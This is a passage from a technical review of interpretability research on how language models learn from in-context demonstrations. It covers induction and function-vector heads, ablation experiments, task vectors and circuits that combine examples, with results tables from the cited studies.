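Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. For example, if patching in one head's average raised the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 9%, the head would score 0.04 on that prompt. The average comes from prompts about many countries, so it can give later components the information that the answer should be a capital, but little information about which one.

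The function-vector score is closer to in-context learning than the induction score is, because it measures a head's effect on tasks with demonstrations, while the induction score measures attention on meaningless text. This gives function-vector heads an advantage in any comparison based on such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others.

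### Removing each kind of head

The 12 models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven came from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2 7B. The 45 tasks included antonyms, capitals, translation, sentiment and picking the fruit out of a list. Each test prompt had ten demonstrations and one test input.

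Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores are related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Function-vector heads were typically in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

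They then removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average over the task dataset. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads became more similar. The two sets of removed heads also overlapped more, so part of the drop in accuracy from removing induction heads could have come from heads that ranked high on both lists.

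Ablation with exclusion is meant to separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads. It removes induction heads in order of their induction score but skips any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so this protects about 20 of them.

With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. They mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, which may help explain why earlier work on small models favoured induction heads.

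The result for the token-loss difference was the opposite. In models with about 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either type did not have a much different effect from removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues' ablations and the later ones are therefore largely compatible, since they measured different abilities.

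Exclusion doesn't completely separate the two kinds of head. It protects only the top 2%, and because the scores are correlated, many of the remaining heads may have some of both properties. The finding about function-vector heads is more secure than the one about induction heads, because accuracy fell even when the strongest induction heads were left intact.

Some tasks with demonstrations do depend on induction heads. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B prompts containing lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to copy. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt performance more than removing random heads. Induction heads are well suited to this task because it consists entirely of copying a sequence in order.

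### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training. Those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

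Two conjectures might explain why some induction heads become function-vector heads during training, but not the reverse. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and training replaces the simpler mechanism with a more effective one. This fits the one-way change, but it does not account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with some other mechanism, and its induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied. This does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour hurts accuracy so much.

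Accuracy on tasks with demonstrations began to rise around training step 1,000, when induction heads formed and long before function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads therefore can't explain the initial rise, though they may explain why accuracy kept improving.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first conjecture by suppressing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a method they call HAPAX. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the context. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data, so training rewarded copying much less once they were excluded.

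At step 5,000, the HAPAX model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model with ordinary training. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever exceeded an induction score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Even a high score did not reliably indicate copying, because six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token that an induction head should copy.

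The HAPAX model still learned from demonstrations. On 34 tasks that require a new answer rather than a word from the prompt, such as naming capitals and antonyms, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in a demonstration by chance. When Şahin and colleagues ruled this out, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still reduced its performance.

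These results weaken the idea that models need a burst of induction heads before they can form function-vector heads. They don't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, since HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. The accuracies are also low. The main comparison uses one training run for each method, although further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. There is clearer evidence that the token-loss difference mainly reflects copying, because it got worse over HAPAX training while accuracy on these tasks held up.

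### More induction heads, but no better learning

If induction heads limit how well a model learns from demonstrations, training that strengthens them should help. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested this by mixing artificial sequences into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens repeated once. The sequences were frequent at first and were gradually removed. Models trained with and without them ran for the same number of steps, so they used the same amount of computation.

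With artificial data added to the natural training text, induction heads appeared in earlier layers in models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, but scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At a billion parameters, the artificial data didn't strengthen the induction heads. The model trained only on natural text had more heads with a positive induction score, and it did better on 19 short tasks like those Todd and colleagues used.

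Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, and separately an equal number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in the average score on those 19 tasks:

| Model | Training text | Without top induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | With repeated sequences | −4.9% | +7.3% |
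| 0.5B | Natural only | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | With repeated sequences | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | With repeated sequences | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Models trained only on natural text lost more at every size when their strongest induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that the artificial data produced redundant induction heads, so that others could take over. A high induction score therefore doesn't show that a model relies on the head. The smallest model is weak evidence for this, since removing random heads improved its score by 17%. Sabry and Belz also chose which heads to remove by induction score alone, so some of them may also have been function-vector heads.

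The way a model gets its layers can change how much it relies on induction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models based on the same 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter design. One had ordinary training. A "grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle, and the copies then trained separately. A "looped" model passed each token through the same block of eight layers twice.

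In the grown model, the 12 heads with the highest final induction scores descended from four heads in the original four layers. Ten of the 12 came from two of those four, which were already strong before the first duplication.

Ablation with exclusion gave the same pattern in all three models as in the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with demonstrations more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models got worse by more than the ordinary one on both measures. These two models also solved more school mathematics problems from demonstrations. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on its training and design, and a ranking from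 one model may not carry over to another of the same size.

### Heads that work against the right answer

So far, a head has counted as important if the model does worse without it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found groups of heads whose removal makes a model do better.

The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits with the label A or B and a fifth pair without one, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". Here the label is A if the digits add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. In "hierarchical" tasks the rule was a comparison like this one, and in "modular" tasks it was whether the sum is divisible by a certain number. Wang measured how strongly a model favours the correct label $y_+$ over the other label $y_-$:

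$$R = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

To find candidates, Wang looked for heads whose direct logit attribution depended on the demonstration labels, and added those with the largest attributions overall. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same test input but different rules. For each pair, Wang ran the model on both prompts, and then ran the second one again with a single head's contribution from the first, allowing only its direct effect on the logits. The score $d_h$ is the share of the difference between the two prompts that this restores:

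$$d_h = \text{mean of}\;\; \frac{R_{\text{patched}} - R_{\text{second}}}{R_{\text{first}} - R_{\text{second}}}$$

Wang called a head with a statistically significant effect a writer if $d_h$ was at least 0.05 and a canceller if $d_h$ was −0.05 or lower. In the 410-million-parameter model on the hierarchical task, one head in layer 11 had an effect of 0.26 and another in the same layer had an effect of −0.22.

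With these labels fixed, Wang set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per setting. The table shows the average change in $R$, in nats, and the accuracy before and after removing the cancellers.

| Task and model | Writers / cancellers | Change without writers | Change without cancellers | Change without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
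| Hierarchical, 410M | 8 / 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 9 / 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10 / 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 8 / 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | 8 / 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11 / 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

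Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, each group has a clear effect on its own, but removing all 14 heads at once produces no average change in $R$, so someone who tested only the combined removal might conclude that the heads play no part in the task. In all six settings, the effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects, so the groups behave much like an ADDER gate.

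The exact cancellation depends on the kind of ablation. When Wang replaced both groups' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, $R$ fell by 0.17 in the first setting. Using averages also makes the writers' role less clear. On the modular task, replacing only the writers' outputs this way raised accuracy in all three models, in one case from 54.6% to 63.4%, even though $R$ fell on average. This can happen when a few large losses pull down the average of $R$ while many small gains turn wrong answers into right ones.

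These small models were tested on artificial tasks, where they chose the right one of two labels only 55–61% of the time. Heads that oppose the right answer may matter less in a model that has mastered the task. Despite the paper's title, Wang also didn't select heads by the function-vector score, and it is unknown how much the two methods' selections overlap. The score can be positive or negative, so ranking heads from highest to lowest would tend to leave out cancellers.

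A head's role can also change with the task. When Wang removed the cancellers listed in the first row of the table while the same model was completing antonyms, the logit of the correct answer fell by 1.56, so on that task these heads supported the correct answer.

### What a list of heads leaves unexplained

Which heads are identified depends on the ranking method. When Wang ranked heads by the absolute size of their effect, the top 20 in the hierarchical settings included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. In the modular settings, the same method found 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports two rankings of function-vector heads that agree on only five or six heads out of ten. Ranking by raw size, without subtracting a baseline, picked heads whose outputs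 were large for reasons unrelated to the task.

A list of heads also omits how those heads depend on others. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes heads in Gemma 2 2B that supply information about an abstract pattern, such as ABB, and "retrieval" heads that use this information to produce the answer. Adding a function vector to the hidden state made the model 89% accurate on ABB without demonstrations. Accuracy stayed at 89% when the researchers removed seven of the supplying heads, but fell to 29% when they instead removed nine retrieval heads. The added vector could replace the heads that normally supply the pattern, but the model still needed later heads to use it.

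The function-vector score already relies on this kind of substitution. A head scores high if adding its average output to the hidden state of a prompt with shuffled labels makes the rest of the model more likely to produce the right answer. The score therefore depends on what later components do with that output as well as on the head itself, but it doesn't show which components those are or how the output changes the hidden state.

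## What does the hidden state hold about the task?

By the middle layers, the hidden state at the last token holds enough information about the task to replace the demonstrations. Two groups of researchers reported this in October 2023. One moved a whole hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations into one without them. The other added up the outputs of selected attention heads and inserted the sum.

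### A hidden state in place of the demonstrations

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model processes a prompt in two stages. Early layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and later layers apply $\theta$ to the test input $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ is the first stage and $f$ is the second. An ordinary run can't test this proposal, because every layer can read both the demonstrations and the test input. Hendel and colleagues separated the stages as follows:

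1. Run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. "Plum" is a dummy, so the saved state contains nothing about the real test input.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and check whether the model answers "Yellow".

After the replacement, the arrow's hidden state contains no information about corn. Attention heads above layer $L$ must fetch that information from the "Corn" token, so the second stage depends on heads even though the experiment only replaces a hidden state.

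The experiment covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, whereas the zero-shot baseline reached only 10–20%. The results varied by task, as these figures for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | Zero-shot | Patched hidden state | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
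| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Next letter | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA models demonstrations of one task while patching in the vector for another. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With demonstrations of the next letter and a vector for capitalisation, it capitalised the letter 77% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the output mostly matched the vector's task.

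### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues began with a similar test. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's hidden state on zero-shot prompts. At layer 12, this made the model give the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then built a more effective vector by adding up the average outputs of the heads with the highest function-vector scores:

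$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j) \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}_{(l,j)}$$

The set $\mathcal{H}$ has 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, and $\bar a^{\,t}_{(l,j)}$ is a head's average output on task $t$. The function vector $v_t$ is the sum of these averages over the heads in $\mathcal{H}$. It was added to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks for zero-shot prompts and prompts with shuffled labels.

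| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with function vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only test inputs that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Adding the average hidden state instead of the vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on the six tasks to 9.5%. One likely reason is that an average hidden state also contains everything else the model computed at that token.

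A function vector fits both kinds of explanation because it shifts the hidden state and is the sum of the average outputs of identified attention heads. In an ordinary run, each of those heads adds its output at its own layer, whereas the function vector adds all their averages at one layer.

The vector also works in prompts that don't resemble a list of demonstrations. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

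It is hard to tell what information a function vector contains. Projecting it onto the unembedding vectors often gives words of the right type, such as plural nouns for the plural task. But when Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that matched the top 100 words of this projection, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. The function vector must therefore contain information that those words don't capture. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measures this gap between a vector's effect and its projection across several models and tasks.

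Some of that information seems to come in separable parts. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J was right in 6% of cases with the vector and 45% with ten demonstrations.

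### What a successful injection proves

If an injected vector makes a model perform a task, the vector is sufficient to trigger the task in that model, but the model may work differently when it has demonstrations to read. The test with conflicting tasks comes closest to normal use. In that test, the model followed the vector over the demonstrations, but the researchers had still overwritten the hidden state.

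Sufficiency is also weak evidence because many vectors can have it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies vectors trained to give a codename such as "City 12345" the meaning of a real city. Subtracting the codename's activations from the city's gives an obvious candidate for such a vector, and it works well in early layers. The trained vectors usually pointed in a very different direction from this candidate, and those trained from different random seeds often pointed in very different directions from one another.

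A vector that works in one setting can also fail in another. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), function vectors from demonstration prompts worked poorly in a model's own traces of a state-tracking task, so the researchers had to estimate the heads' average outputs from the traces instead.

An injection also doesn't show what later layers do with the vector. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later components must process them before they can affect the output. Hendel and colleagues say they don't explain how the model forms or uses a task vector.

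### The rank-one limit

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. In a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax, this strictly limits what the vector can express. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and output of demonstration $i$, one attention layer of this kind can predict, up to a constant factor,

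$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}) = W x_{\text{test}}, \qquad W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

Each demonstration contributes a matrix of rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single line. Several such matrices can add up to one of higher rank. A task vector instead blends the inputs and the outputs first, with weights $\beta_i$, and the resulting matrix always has rank one:

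$$W_{\text{task vector}} = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

Switching the case of a letter is a mapping that this rules out. Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), with the demonstrations a → A and A → a. The two demonstrations give the first matrix below, and blending them with equal weights gives the second:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{task vector}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

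The first matrix swaps the two letters correctly. The second turns either letter into (1, 1), which is equally close to "a" and "A". Other weights don't help, since the paper proves that a rank-one matrix can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

Llama-7B showed a similar pattern. The table shows its accuracy with ten demonstrations and with a task vector, first on one-way tasks and then on tasks that mix both directions.

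| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, task vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |

On the case task, the model with the task vector typically chose the right letter but guessed its case, as in the worked example. The results on the language tasks are less clear, because accuracy with demonstrations also fell when the directions were mixed. Copying and antonyms, which the paper treats as the cases $y = x$ and $y = -x$, were exceptions. The task vector reached 98% accuracy on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% with demonstrations.

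Several vectors might express a two-way mapping even if one can't. The researchers put a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt with one to four demonstrations. In Llama-13B, this improved accuracy on two-way tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over a single vector. The proof assumes attention without softmax and a vector that works like a demonstration, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear network that uses one vector to select a more complex mapping.

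### Training the vector

Some task vectors may have low accuracy because of how researchers extract them. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a vector directly. They kept the model's weights fixed, added a vector $\theta$ to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt, and adjusted $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $y$ is the correct label.

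At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5% on seven datasets, compared with 37.8% for a patched hidden state and 37.3% for a function vector. Prompting with eight demonstrations gave slightly less than 80%. A vector trained for the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last reached 78.4%, while the two extracted vectors scored below 3% at that position. Trained vectors also kept some of their effect in late layers.

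A single added vector can therefore do much more than the extracted vectors do. But this is weaker evidence of how demonstrations work, because optimising the vector for correct labels by gradient descent is a very small form of fine-tuning. The trained vectors were more accurate than the demonstrations, so they must have led to different predictions on some inputs.

A trained vector holds, among other things, the set of possible labels. Yang and colleagues trained a vector for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on RTE, a similar dataset with the same two labels, "true" and "false". It scored 46.2% on RTE and between 0% and 1.3% on five datasets with other labels. With two possible labels, 46.2% is no better than guessing, so the vector transferred the labels but apparently not the rule for choosing between them.

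Yang and colleagues also traced how later layers use a trained vector $\theta$. A later head at the last token copies $W_O W_V \theta$ from that token, scaled by its attention weight. They summed $W_O W_V \theta$ over all later heads, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$, and injected it in place of $\theta$. (They also added $\theta$ to the final hidden state, which mattered little.) The replacement recovered much of the gain in accuracy. The sum covers only what heads copy, so it leaves out any effect of $\theta$ on where they attend.

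On sentiment classification, the combined effect of all later layers on the vector was close to linear:

$$h'^{(L)} - h^{(L)} \approx W_{(l)}\,\theta$$

Here $h^{(L)}$ and $h'^{(L)}$ are the final hidden states without and with the vector added at layer $l$. Yang and colleagues used the fitted matrix $W_{(l)}$ to construct a replacement vector, which worked about as well as the trained one at most layers. The matrix mainly rotates vectors added at early layers towards the labels' unembedding vectors, and mainly changes the length of those added at late layers. Hewitt notes that the architecture doesn't guarantee such linearity, but it held approximately in this case.

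### Matching the whole prediction

Accuracy is a coarse test of whether a vector reproduces the effect of demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if its performance comes close to that with demonstrations and exceeds zero-shot performance. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compare the probabilities of all the labels instead:

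$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{demonstrations}}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose that demonstrations give "positive" a probability of 0.90, while one vector gives it 0.60 and another 0.88. Both vectors produce the right answer, but the divergence is about 0.23 nats for the first and 0.002 nats for the second.

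Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of making task vectors on four datasets and two models, with 20 random sets of demonstrations in each case. Lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value. Calculating the divergence doesn't require labels for the test inputs.

They then designed a method to reduce the divergence. It uses 256 unlabelled inputs to fit a matrix $W$ that predicts, from the final zero-shot hidden state, how demonstrations would change that state:

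$$v(x) = W h_{\text{zero-shot}}(x) \approx h_{\text{demonstrations}}(x) - h_{\text{zero-shot}}(x)$$

On eight datasets, LLaMA-2-13B averaged 79.5% with this method, compared with 70.2% with the best earlier method and 83.0% with 30 demonstrations. Unlike the vectors above, $v(x)$ depends on the test input.

However, a low divergence doesn't show that the vector works the way demonstrations do. This method changes only the final hidden state, so it copies the result of in-context learning without using the layers that normally produce it. Kwon and colleagues also transferred vectors from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's accuracy was 73.6% with its own vectors and 80.0% with the transferred ones, which it could not have computed from the demonstrations itself.

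### Mixtures of known tasks

When researchers train small transformers on synthetic sequences, they know every task in the training data, so they can examine normal use more closely. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences from $K$ Markov chains. Each chain has ten states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Each task is to predict one chain.

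With few chains, the model memorises them and uses the sequence to work out which one it is seeing. The first attention layer brings each state together with the one before it, and the first MLP turns each pair into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next:

$$\bar\lambda_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad p(s_{n+1}) = \mathrm{MLP}_2(s_n, \bar\lambda_n)$$

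The average $\bar\lambda_n$ is a task vector that the model itself forms and uses. When Gibson and colleagues replaced it with the average from another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the other chain. The rank-one limit doesn't apply here, because the second MLP can retrieve a table of transition probabilities from a single vector even though the table generally has a rank above one.

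Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied what the hidden state looks like while the model is still unsure of the task. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. For each task $k$, they defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average hidden state on long sequences from that task minus the average over all tasks. At position $t$, the hidden state was approximately

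$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \beta_{t,k} = 1$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the overall average and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ closely follow the Bayesian probability of each task given the sequence so far. With three dice, for instance, the weights start near one third each and shift towards the die being rolled as the rolls accumulate. The formula fits less well in the last layers of the regression and Markov models.

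Yan and colleagues then replaced these weights with random ones. The models' predictions moved towards those the new weights implied, with the KL divergence falling from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. The mixture therefore affects the prediction.

### New tasks

A mixture of known tasks helps little when a sequence comes from a task the model has never seen. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more than about 94 chains instead formed an induction head, which also works on new chains because it takes its estimate from the sequence itself. With fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains, longer training eventually led the model back to memorising. Task vectors could support new chains too, but only if they had enough entries to hold all the transition probabilities and the training data was varied enough.

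Yan and colleagues found a related change in the hidden states of models trained on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. When there were many rare tasks, the hidden states on new tasks became nearly orthogonal to the task vectors of the common ones. To test whether this mattered, they subtracted parts of the hidden state in the middle layers, first along the task vectors and then along other directions found with held-out data from the rare tasks. The table gives the share of the improvement from context that each intervention eliminated. A figure above 100% means predictions became worse than without context.

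| Sequences | Task-vector directions: common tasks | Task-vector directions: new tasks | Other directions: common tasks | Other directions: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Intervening on random directions lowers performance by only 2–3%, so the effect on new tasks isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The directions used for new tasks encode statistics of the sequence, such as how often one state follows another in a Markov chain. An induction head can supply this kind of information, but Yan and colleagues examined only hidden states and didn't identify the heads that write it.

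Some tasks have no compact task vector. Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random tokens. In these strings, predicting the next bracket can depend on a much earlier one. The hidden state encoded the whole string of brackets so far. At some positions, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state.

Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained language models on word tasks such as antonyms and translation. With more demonstrations, the hidden states moved towards the task vector of the correct task. When an unnatural change to the input or the answer made the task unfamiliar, the hidden states stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was an exception to the usual pattern across layers. This evidence is only observational because they did not intervene on the pretrained models' hidden states,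 as they had with the small models.

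## How do the separate examples combine at the last token?

Attention heads at the last token gather information from every demonstration, and the result is close to a weighted sum with one term per demonstration. The terms depend on each other because heads in earlier layers have already passed information between the demonstrations, which changes both what each demonstration contributes and how much weight it gets.

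### Copying the label of a similar example

A model could combine demonstrations by finding those that resemble the test input and copying their labels. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) proposed this mechanism for sentence classification. The experiments used the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn which label to give only from the prompt. In both Llama-7B and GPT-J, Yu and Ananiadou found six heads that support "foo" and six that support "bar". Removing the six that support the correct label lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over both models and five datasets.

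Yu and Ananiadou then swapped the labels in the demonstrations, which changed the right answer from "foo" to "bar". In Llama-7B, the "bar" heads now gave 91% more attention to the "bar" tokens, but the information they copied from each one favoured "bar" about 10% less. The prediction therefore changed mainly because the attention weights changed. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that query and key vectors measure how similar the test input is to each demonstration, while the value and output matrices extract the label.

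Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe a similar process in three steps:

1. The colon before each label takes in the meaning of the text that precedes it.
2. The label token copies this from the colon, so its hidden state represents both the text and the label.
3. Heads at the last colon attend to label tokens whose text resembles the test input, and copy their labels.

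The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches similar meanings instead of identical tokens. Cho and colleagues tested the steps by blocking the attention that each one requires in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations, the intact model averaged 68.6% on six classification datasets.

| Blocked attention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From each demonstration's text to its colon | −30.6 |
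| From the test input to the last colon | −28.4 |
| From each demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the last colon | −10.2 |
| *For comparison: no demonstrations* | −17.9 |

Blocking equal numbers of random connections lowered performance by at most 1.6 points, so the model does use these routes. But blocking the route through the labels hurts less than leaving out the demonstrations, so it can't be the only route from the demonstrations to the last colon. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to parallel routes. For example, an earlier colon has already gathered labels from the demonstrations before it, and the last colon can copy the result. The small effect of blocking the second step suggests that label tokens can also get the necessary information without the colon.

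### Which connections are enough?

Blocking a connection can show that a model uses it, but not that it is enough to produce the answer. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few connections are enough in Gemma-2 2B, using five word tasks. They kept some connections between parts of the prompt and corrupted all the others. To corrupt a connection, they replaced the keys and values that one part of the prompt reads from another with those from a prompt of random words. They did this in all layers and heads, while the rest of the prompt still read the original keys and values.

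Bakalova and colleagues call the simplest set of connections the parallel circuit. It connects each demonstration's input to its output, each output to the last token, and the test input to the last token, so demonstrations receive nothing from one another. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations. For the last column, they added connections from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. For capitalisation, they instead connected each output to all later outputs.

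| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With connections between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | Not needed |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |

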